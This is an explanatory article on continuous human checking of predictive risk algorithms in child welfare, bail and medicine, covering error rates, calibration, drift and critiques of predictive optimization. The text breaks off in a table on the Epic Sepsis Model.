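# Continuous Human Checking of Predictive Algorithms: The Case for It, Its Costs and Its Biases

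## What does it mean to check a predictive algorithm?

A predictive algorithm is a formula or trained model that estimates how likely a future outcome is for a particular person or case. The people who see these estimates include judges setting the terms of a defendant's release before trial, child welfare staff deciding which reports of neglect to investigate, and doctors choosing between treatments. Some tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant. Others draw on hundreds of variables. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concluded that most tools used there appear to rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

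Every one of these tools makes mistakes, which can lead a court to hold someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or an agency to leave a child in a dangerous home. One answer is that organisations should use predictive algorithms in high-stakes decisions only while people keep checking them. Checking can mean that a person looks at a single prediction before anyone acts on it, or that an analyst compares thousands of past predictions with what later happened. Evidence about one kind of checking is often of little use in judging the other.

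### One prediction, from records to outcome

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's human services department described the procedure in a summary of research on the tool (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener records the allegations, identifies who lives in the household and looks up their names in the county's data warehouse. The records held there are the input data. The county built its first model from nearly 77,000 earlier referrals and 800 items of administrative data. The current version estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and software converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20. As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova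 explained in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), each point on the original scale represented 5% of cases, ranked by predicted risk.

A score produces a recommendation only once someone sets a threshold. Under the 2024 rules, a case defaulted to "investigate" if the score was 18 or more and the household had a child under 16. It defaulted to "do not investigate" if the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven. This default is the tool's recommendation. Supervisors then make the decision and may override the default, which the county reports they do regularly. If an investigation goes ahead, the investigator never sees the score. The outcome is whether a judge orders a removal within two years.

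Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. But the model predicts removal from the home, a court decision that may not follow even when a child is suffering. Anyone who later checks the predictions against the record is therefore comparing them with removals rather than harm. Early versions also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

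Bail decisions follow the same sequence with simpler parts. *How the PSA Works* describes the Public Safety Assessment and is published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool. According to that account, the tool assigns points for facts such as age at arrest, pending charges and missed court dates. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a violent arrest. A locally written table matches scores to release conditions, and a judge decides.

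### False alarms, misses and a worked example

Suppose a tool scores 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 will have the outcome it predicts. It flags 1,800 as high risk. Later sections use these invented numbers again.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,400 (false alarms) | 1,800 |
| Not flagged | 600 (misses) | 7,600 | 8,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

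A false alarm is a flag on a case in which the outcome would not occur, and a miss is an unflagged case in which it does. The base rate is the share of everyone scored for whom the outcome occurs, here 10%. Of the 1,800 flags, 400 (22%) are correct. The other 1,400 are false alarms, which together with the 600 misses make 2,000 cases that look wrong in hindsight.

The tool is right 80% of the time, but that figure is close to useless because a tool that never flagged anyone would be right 90% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about reoffending. Where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is more than 95% accurate.

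A prediction that proves wrong in hindsight is weaker evidence against an algorithm than it seems, because the risk estimate behind it may have been correct. If 100 people each have a 22% risk, and a tool estimates that risk correctly and flags them all, on average 78 of the flags will be false alarms. Part of the error in any forecast of human behaviour arises because the future is undetermined, and neither a better formula nor a better reviewer can remove that part.

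Two further measures describe the scores themselves. AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a person picked at random from the 1,000 who will have the outcome than to one picked at random from the 9,000 who will not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The invented tool's results are roughly what a model with an AUC of 0.70 would produce.

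AUC does not reveal how often a flag is right, because it takes no account of the base rate. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a mathematical study of attempts to predict violent crime, gives approximate figures for a model with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of its flags are right when half of all people have the outcome, about 25% when one in ten does, and about 10% when three in a hundred do. The calculation needs only the base rate and the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the tool flags people who will have the outcome divided by the rate at which it flags people who will not:

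share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + (1 − base rate) / base rate × 1 / likelihood ratio)

In the example, the tool flags 40% of the people who will have the outcome and 15.6% of the rest, a ratio of about 2.6. With a base rate of 10%, the formula gives 22%, as in the table.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 people it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the patients. But a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then be advised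 against the more extensive operation.

Lowering the threshold makes a tool miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. If the scores of both groups in the example follow bell curves of equal width, catching 600 of the 1,000 instead of 400 would increase false alarms from 1,400 to about 2,750. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a threshold of 10% for advanced ovarian surgery means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. They report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. Checking a tool can therefore show how many errors it makes at a given threshold, but somebody still has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

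### Case review and outcome checking

In case review, a person looks at a single prediction and may change the decision based on it. In outcome checking, someone compares many past predictions and decisions with what later happened. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "real-time" oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight of how a tool performs over many cases. Its example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who sees an error in one patient's result overrides the software for that patient. A clinical safety officer looks at the pattern of errors over days or weeks, and a hospital committee may then restrict the software to certain groups of patients. The paper adds a separate "compliance" role for staff who enforce regulations and contracts.

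The main advantage of case review is that a person can still step in before an output takes effect. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, considers oversight during live operation the most consequential kind for this reason. The EDPS also warns that adding a person to the process does not in itself produce better results.

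Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks. A call screener has heard the caller's account, and a judge sees the defendant in person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the same access also introduces noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

A reviewer cannot tell from one defendant's file that only 22% of the tool's flags turn out to be right, or that people with a stated risk of 10% have the outcome 20% of the time. These rates can be measured only across groups of people, and only after time has passed. A reviewer who opens only flagged cases will also never see the 600 misses in the example, because they are among the 8,200 people the tool did not flag.

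Outcome checking can bring all of this to light, given outcomes that someone has recorded. Developers, agency analysts or outside researchers do the work, usually on a schedule. For the PSA, APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025) sets out the following timetable:

- test the tool on local data before using it or, failing that, after one year of use;
- repeat the test every few years;
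- measure outcomes monthly, quarterly or twice a year;
- have a team that includes community members review pretrial practice at least every three to six months.

This wider view takes longer to get. In Allegheny County the outcome window is two years, so an analyst can't fully judge a score given today until two years from now. By then a false alarm has already led to an investigation, and the analyst's finding can help only families scored later.

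A fault in the Allegheny tool shows the difference between reviewing single cases and checking many together. After the county began using the tool, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some screeners saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this was a mild test. Still, case review reduced the fault's effect before anyone had identified it, which happened only some time after launch. A false zero in one family's file looks just like a family with no history, but the pattern is easy to see when someone recalculates the inputs for many cases, as the researchers did.

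Recalculating inputs and auditing reviewers' decisions can both be done without knowing outcomes, so neither is outcome checking. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes recording and analysing every override and sampling the decision logs (for example, 10% of the total). Such an audit measures how often staff disagree with the tool, but the auditor also needs data on what happened afterwards to learn who was right.

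### Three arrangements for human involvement

Organisations can involve people more or less closely in an algorithm's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses a common set of labels for these arrangements. A human "in the loop" approves every decision. A human "on the loop" lets the system run by itself and steps in on exceptions. A human "over the loop" reviews only aggregate performance.

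In the example, approving every decision means 10,000 reviews. If the organisation reviews only flagged cases, as the exceptions, the number falls to 1,800, but nobody looks for the 600 misses. Someone who reviews totals opens no individual files and might learn a year or two later that 1,400 of the flags were false alarms. Darapaneni and colleagues note that reviewing totals copes best with large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late.

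Real systems mix the three. In Allegheny County, a screener handles every call, the software sets a default for the highest and lowest scores, supervisors can reverse that default, and researchers have studied the results over several years. The labels also describe a reviewer's position in the organisation, not how carefully the reviewer checks. A reviewer who accepts outputs mainly because a computer produced them, a habit known as automation bias, is only nominally in the loop. In the EDPS's view, the process is then effectively automated.

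### What the argument depends on

The case for using these tools only under continuous checking rests on the answers to three questions.

1. Are the models good enough to use at all? The EDPS holds that oversight cannot stand in for sound design, and that an organisation should not put into service a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. That rules out defending a poor model on the ground that someone is watching it.
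2. Can people check them? Reviewers would have to recognise wrong predictions more often than they spoil right ones, and analysts would need outcomes that give a fair picture of the tool's errors.
3. Is checking worth its price? Reading 1,800 files takes staff time that an agency could spend on the families themselves, and following up 10,000 people for two years costs money as well.

A favourable answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a favourable answer to the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that a tool may predict better than judges when researchers test it alone, yet fail to improve decisions when judges receive its predictions as advice.

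## Why do critics say predictive algorithms make too many errors to be left alone?

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by four researchers at Princeton and Microsoft (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), is the broadest attack on these tools. It coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes, where someone uses the predictions to make decisions about individuals. The word "optimization" refers to how software finds the decision rule, by searching past data for whatever rule predicts the chosen outcome most accurately, rather than people debating a rule and writing it down.

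A college uses predictive optimization if it admits the applicants whom a model predicts will earn the best first-year grades. Admitting everyone above a certain test score does not count, because that is a hand-written rule. A model that imitates past admissions officers does not count either, because it automates their judgment.

The boundary is blurred in practice, because some models are almost as simple as hand-written rules and some decision-makers treat a score as one factor among several. Wang and colleagues say their objections apply more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition. The objections therefore apply more to a lender that approves most loans automatically than to a judge who glances at a points score.

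### How the critics chose their cases

Wang and colleagues read 387 reports, articles and web pages. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a machine learning conference and descriptions of prediction contests. They found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and picked eight that were still in use, had enough documentation to study, and were widely used with serious consequences.

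| System | What it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest or a missed court date | Pretrial release or bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster placement or repeat referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Whether to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Staying enrolled or graduating | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Loan repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
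| Facebook suicide prediction | An assessment of high suicide risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Entry to a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure a life, and at what rate |

The team then read more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems and selected seven criticisms, according to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a plain-language account of the project. The team checked each criticism against eight systems and found at least some evidence for it in all 56 combinations.

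The strength of that evidence varies. Wang and colleagues mark the evidence for 34 of the 56 entries as partial or circumstantial, including all seven for the life insurance tool Velogica. They attribute this to secretive developers and a shortage of research, and deny that the evidence is weak as a result. But they chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random, and their table records whether a flaw is present, not how much harm it does. The table is therefore good evidence that the flaws are widespread among prominent systems, but it can't show how often a typical system fails.

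### The seven flaws

Wang and colleagues first object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly flag a student as likely to drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if she is leaving to move to another city. A decision can also change the outcome, which can make a prediction self-fulfilling. For example, setting higher bail because a defendant looks risky may make that defendant more likely to reoffend.

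Developers also tend to predict something they can measure instead of what they care about. Optum's ImpactPro was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted healthcare costs, which understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) recounts that, as a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Checking outcomes would not necessarily have exposed the fault, because the predictions appeared well calibrated for both groups when researchers compared them with costs.

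Critics also object that the people a tool scores often differ from the people in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment used 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted the tool, the base rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Wang and colleagues say its risk thresholds therefore led courts there to detain too many people. If the invented tool from the previous section were used where 1% of people had the outcome instead of 10%, and it still flagged the same shares of people with and without the outcome, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 22% to about 2.5%.

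Prediction has limits even with suitable data. Wang and colleagues examine a proposal to ration hip and knee replacements by predicting which patients would die within a year of surgery, too soon to benefit much. Its proponents estimate that withholding surgery from the riskiest tenth would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. About 79% of the flags would be false alarms, nearly the same share as in the invented example.

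Error rates can differ between groups even after every possible adjustment to the algorithm. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people, and in both groups 60% of the people it flags reoffend, as do 20% of those it does not flag, so a flag means the same thing in each group. If 500 people in one group reoffend, the tool must have flagged 750, including 300 who did not reoffend, or 60% of the group's non-reoffenders. If 300 people in the other group reoffend, the tool must have flagged 250, including 100 who did not reoffend, or 14% of that group's non-reoffenders. Equalising these false-alarm rates would make a flag mean something different in each group.

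This arithmetic lies behind the best-known dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that its false-alarm rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants (Narayanan, 2025, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*). The tool did satisfy other definitions of fairness, including calibration.

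People also need a way to contest a decision. Wang and colleagues say this requires seeing the data, understanding how the model used them and having someone review an appeal. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants could not correct the information. Proper appeals would take a lot of staff time, reducing the savings that developers advertise.

The last objection is that people change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An American proposal would have allocated donor kidneys according to how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Patients would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, so they would have had less reason to protect them. That worry was one reason the proposal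 failed.

### Illegitimate unless the developer shows otherwise

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws arise from steps every developer has to take, such as choosing a target and collecting past data, so we should expect new systems to have them too. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", and that the developer and the organisation using a system must show at least that it delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency the developer promises. The team drew up 27 questions for them to answer before deployment.

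Wang and colleagues argue that an organisation that can't answer their objections to a predictive system should not use it, even with human oversight. This is a much stronger claim than that organisations should add a human reviewer. A case reviewer, for example, cannot turn a prediction of healthcare costs into a prediction of need. Wang and colleagues object to both COMPAS and Allegheny County's screening tool, although judges already make the final decision when courts use COMPAS and the county's supervisors can override its tool.

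*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an essay from the same research project, questions the use of human review as a defence. It describes vendors who sell full automation, then point to fine print requiring a person to make the final decision when errors come to light. Toronto used a tool to predict when public beaches would be safe for swimming, but the beaches stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe. Officials said a human always made the final decision, but did not answer questions about how often that person had overruled the tool.

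The presumption allows exceptions. Wang and colleagues see little wrong with a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements. They hold systems to a higher standard when the state makes the decision, when the consequences are severe, or when people have nowhere else to go. A flawed system might still be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm. Their proposed alternatives include simpler models under institutional oversight, lotteries among qualified applicants, and public categories like those American authorities used to ration the first COVID-19 vaccines.

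### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, officials treated a prediction as proof. In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to look for fraud among parents who received childcare benefits. According to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, one of its inputs was whether a person had dual nationality, and people with Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality were more likely to be flagged. The authorities accused people of fraud based on correlations the algorithm found, without other evidence.

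The tax authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents and often told them to repay hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the accusations resulted from incorrect data, which the parents had no way of discovering. The algorithm stayed in use for more than six years. The prime minister and his cabinet later resigned, and the tax authorities paid a fine of €3.7 million.

The essay also says that people reviewed every case before the algorithm arrived, and that nobody could override it afterwards. But giving an official that power again might not have been enough. A reviewer who saw only a flag and an incorrect record would have had little reason to doubt either, while the parents, who knew the facts, could not see the record. Narayanan accordingly treats the scandal as a failure to provide procedural protections such as explanations and appeals. Neither account gives the proportion of the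 algorithm's flags that were wrong, so the case is better evidence of the harm a false alarm can do than of how often false alarms occur.

### How accurate are the tools?

Criminal justice has the most published figures on prediction errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. At those levels, a tool misranks 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs of people with different outcomes.

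A second review covered nine tools used in sentencing and found a wider range, from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples may explain some of the extreme results. Very few studies report calibration, so courts seldom know whether the stated risks match actual rates.

When one person in ten has the outcome, most flags from tools like these are wrong, as the previous section showed. This is a strong reason not to treat a flag as conclusive, but a weaker reason to stop using the tool. In the invented example, 22% of flagged people have the outcome, compared with 7% of those not flagged, and an agency with limited staff could make good use of that difference.

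Private tools are harder to judge. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, vendors of hiring software have never let outsiders audit whether their products predict job performance. One of the few outside tests was of Retorio, which rates job candidates from video. Retorio gave the same video much higher scores after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

### Why better software may not be enough

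Some critics think predictive algorithms make errors mainly because the outcomes themselves are hard to predict. Their best-known evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, a contest based on an American study that had followed more than 4,200 families since the birth of a child. Hundreds of researchers received data collected up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had experienced material hardship, eviction, a layoff or job training. The organisers tested the entries on families whose outcomes the contestants had not seen.

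*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best R² scores among the 160 models were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average for everyone. The winning models did only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked by hand.

R² can make a prediction of a yes-or-no event look worse than it is. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* warns that the Challenge's scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 6% of families had been evicted and 21% had experienced a layoff. The invented tool's flagged group has three times the risk of the rest, yet the tool would have an R² of only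 about 0.04 if it gave everyone in each group that group's average risk. So a score of 0.03 rules out confident predictions about individual families, but it does not show that ranking them by risk would be useless.

The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. A regression with a single variable usually came close to the complex model, with a median difference of 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53).

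Cantrell and colleagues caution against applying these results directly to working tools. Their sample of 2,121 families was small compared with government records, and they predicted six years ahead, whereas social services often need forecasts for the next few weeks or months. But the survey recorded far more about each family than an agency's files usually do, and the models were not tested under conditions that had changed since training. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to learn why such forecasts fail. Citing that work, Cantrell and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls with time because small differences between people grow and important events intervene.

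### Are unaided people any better?

If a family's future is hard for an algorithm to predict, it is hard for caseworkers and judges to predict too. Defenders of these tools argue that they should be compared with people working unaided, whose judgment Wang and colleagues themselves describe as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary.

Dressel and Farid (2018) compared the COMPAS algorithm with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with two inputs performed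 almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

The experiment made the task unusually easy for people, which weakens the claim critics often make that this result proves COMPAS is no better than an amateur. The descriptions contained only a few facts, all of them relevant. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could adjust, whereas a judge may wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved, or never find out.

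Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and gave feedback to only some of them. Feedback made little difference on the original task, where participants were right 64% of the time with it and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Of those defendants, 48% had been re-arrested. Feedback made a large difference when the task was to predict arrest for a violent crime, which happened in 11% of cases. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, compared with 89% for COMPAS.

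A forecast that nobody would be arrested for violence would also have scored about 89%. The participants did worse because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

Ranking people by risk gives a fairer test, and on this test extra information helped the statistical models more than the participants. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants about each offender's education, employment, drug use and other circumstances, but gave them no feedback. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest included 58% of the people who later returned to prison, compared with an expected 50% for a half picked at random. The figure was 74% for an established risk tool called the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own regression.

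These results cast doubt on whether a reviewer can correct a weak model. A person who predicts worse than the tool from a given file has no obvious way to improve on it by rereading that file. The reviewer would need to have information the tool lacks, or make different mistakes. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) reanalysed the Broward County cases and offers some evidence of different mistakes. People were better at identifying defendants who reoffended, and COMPAS was better at identifying those who did not. Part of the difference may be that people gave slightly higher risk scores on average, which catches more reoffenders but also produces more false alarms.

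The participants in these experiments were members of the public reading tidy summaries, so the results are weak evidence of how judges perform. Studies of real courts are harder to interpret and do not agree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions favoured an algorithm over judges, while an analysis of the Wisconsin bail trial found that following the Public Safety Assessment would have produced more errors than judges deciding alone.

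### Do newer models predict better?

Most of this evidence concerns simple statistical formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine learning system in use for criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The poor performance of older tools therefore does not establish what current models can do.

Earlier generations of machine learning offered little improvement. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of models for predicting reoffending, found an average AUC of 0.74, with more complex methods performing about as well as ordinary regression. Large language models did no better at first. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave the Broward County cases to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, which are now several generations old. None was more accurate than COMPAS or the human participants,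 and all three predicted too much reoffending.

Newer studies suggest that new information improves predictions more than a better model does. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model given only the same few standard facts as a sentencing dataset's ordinary variables produced predictions of reoffending that added nothing to those variables. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used language models to extract information from text messages, which raised the AUC for reoffending to as much as 0.72, an improvement of up to 35% on a model without the messages. Judging by those figures, the model without the messages was barely better than guessing, and the improved one is still within the range of the old pretrial tools.

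The most demanding recent test outside criminal justice was a contest to predict births in the Netherlands, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026). In it, 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years, some using official records covering about six million people. The organisers used the F1 score, which combines the share of births a model catches with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1. The best entry, a well-established method based on decision trees, scored 0.59. A fine-tuned language model and a model built to process life histories as sequences both scored 0.57.

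Chance explains only part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception and pregnancy and estimated that a model using the official records could score at most 0.88 to 0.96. More records of the same kind would probably not close the gap, since accuracy hardly improved beyond 100,000 people. Asking people about their plans helped much more. Models trained on a survey of under 1,400 people scored up to 0.76, and a model using only a question about whether and when someone intended to have children scored 0.64. The scores are not directly comparable with those from the official records because births were more common in the survey, but the best survey model also did better when the organisers tested both kinds of model on the same people.

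*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, which used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, reports more encouraging results. Cantrell and colleagues consider it an open question how well the newest models designed for tables of data perform. The evidence so far does not justify assuming either that current models are still as weak as the old formulas or that they have overcome the limits critics describe.

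Some of the seven flaws would remain even if the algorithms predicted better. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In child welfare, a useful prediction estimates what would happen to a child if nobody stepped in. Recorded outcomes don't show this directly, because some children received help that lowered their risk. A model that doesn't account for that help will rate children who respond well to it as low-risk, and the agency may then leave them without it.

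Without a hint about the problem, six models tested in August 2026 never dealt with it in the child welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models, tested in September, dealt with it in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. More than half of the newer models' child welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but didn't deal with it adequately in the code. Nearly every response was correct when the researchers specified the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the method.

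## Why check continuously when a model was tested before use?

Developers usually test a predictive algorithm before anyone relies on it. The argument for checking it throughout its use as well has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Errors in high-stakes decisions do serious harm.
2. A model that was accurate elsewhere, or at an earlier time, may not be accurate here and now.
3. An organisation that uses one model for thousands of cases repeats the model's errors across all of them.
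4. The people harmed by an error often cannot detect it or contest it.
5. Therefore, an organisation should use such a model only while it keeps collecting evidence from real outcomes, and while someone has the power to change or stop the system.

Few people dispute that these errors do serious harm. False alarms left thousands of Dutch parents with enormous debts, and in a hospital a miss can be fatal. The argument for continuous checking is limited to uses where errors are this serious, since a travel agency that emails the wrong customers has little reason to pay for an auditor. The argument depends much more on whether a model that was accurate in testing stays accurate in use.

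### Differences between places

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect a medical model's accuracy to vary. Patients differ from place to place, staff measure and record things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. A successful test therefore shows only that the model worked in one setting during one period, and no number of tests can guarantee that it will work in another hospital.

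Patients with the same condition can differ a great deal. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Because malignant tumours were less common at the other centres, a smaller share of the same model's flags would tend to be right there.

Differences in how clinicians record information can also affect a model's predictions. In another study of ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians noted whether each patient was using hormonal therapy. The share of patients recorded as users ranged from roughly 0% to 20%, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others. A model that used this item could give two similar women different risks because different clinicians had filled in their forms.

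A model can also rely on features of a hospital that have nothing to do with the patient's body. One model detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, weight and similar traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from the circumstances of the scan, which would differ in another hospital.

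### Drift

A model can become less accurate over time because the people, the data or the link between them and the outcome change. This change is called drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Patients had become older, which raised their scores, while surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUC showed no steady decline, so an analyst who tracked only that measure would have missed the problem.

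Predictions of crime can also become less accurate as conditions change. For *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues trained models on Chicago residents born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The models were well calibrated for that generation. For people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as crime was falling, they overestimated the risk of arrest by 56% or 89%, depending on the model. They did so for every racial group studied.

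The ranking of individuals also changed. On average, only about half of the younger people these models placed in the riskiest quarter would also have been there under a model trained on their own generation. Montana and colleagues built the models for the study from data on 1,057 people. Their results are good evidence that social change can make a risk tool unreliable, but not of how far any particular court's tool has drifted.

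A much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a tool in daily use at the US Veterans Health Administration. The tool scores more than five million patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The study compared scores from 2016 to 2020 with what happened to the patients. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which amounted to about 18,000 additional false alarms.

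Most of that change occurred because the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, while the tool still flagged a tenth of patients. At both the beginning and the end, it caught about 48% of the people who had the outcome. The AUC was stable, although the estimates for the highest-risk patients became less well calibrated. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, so a check every few months would have found little until conditions suddenly changed.

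Elsewhere, drift began within months. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody altered the models. One of them predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.80 in the test before use and 0.79 in the first six months afterwards. Over the same period its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86, and later to 0.69. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the model's high estimates tend to be too high and its low estimates too low.

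This decline correlated more closely with changes in data recording than with changes in the patients. Increasingly, recent vital signs or laboratory results were not yet in the record when the software calculated a score. These correlations from four systems do not prove that late data caused the decline, but they suggest that a hospital can disrupt a model just by changing how staff enter information.

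### The Epic Sepsis Model

Many American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that scored each patient every 15 minutes to warn staff of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. They compared its scores with actual sepsis cases across 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were as follows:

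| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
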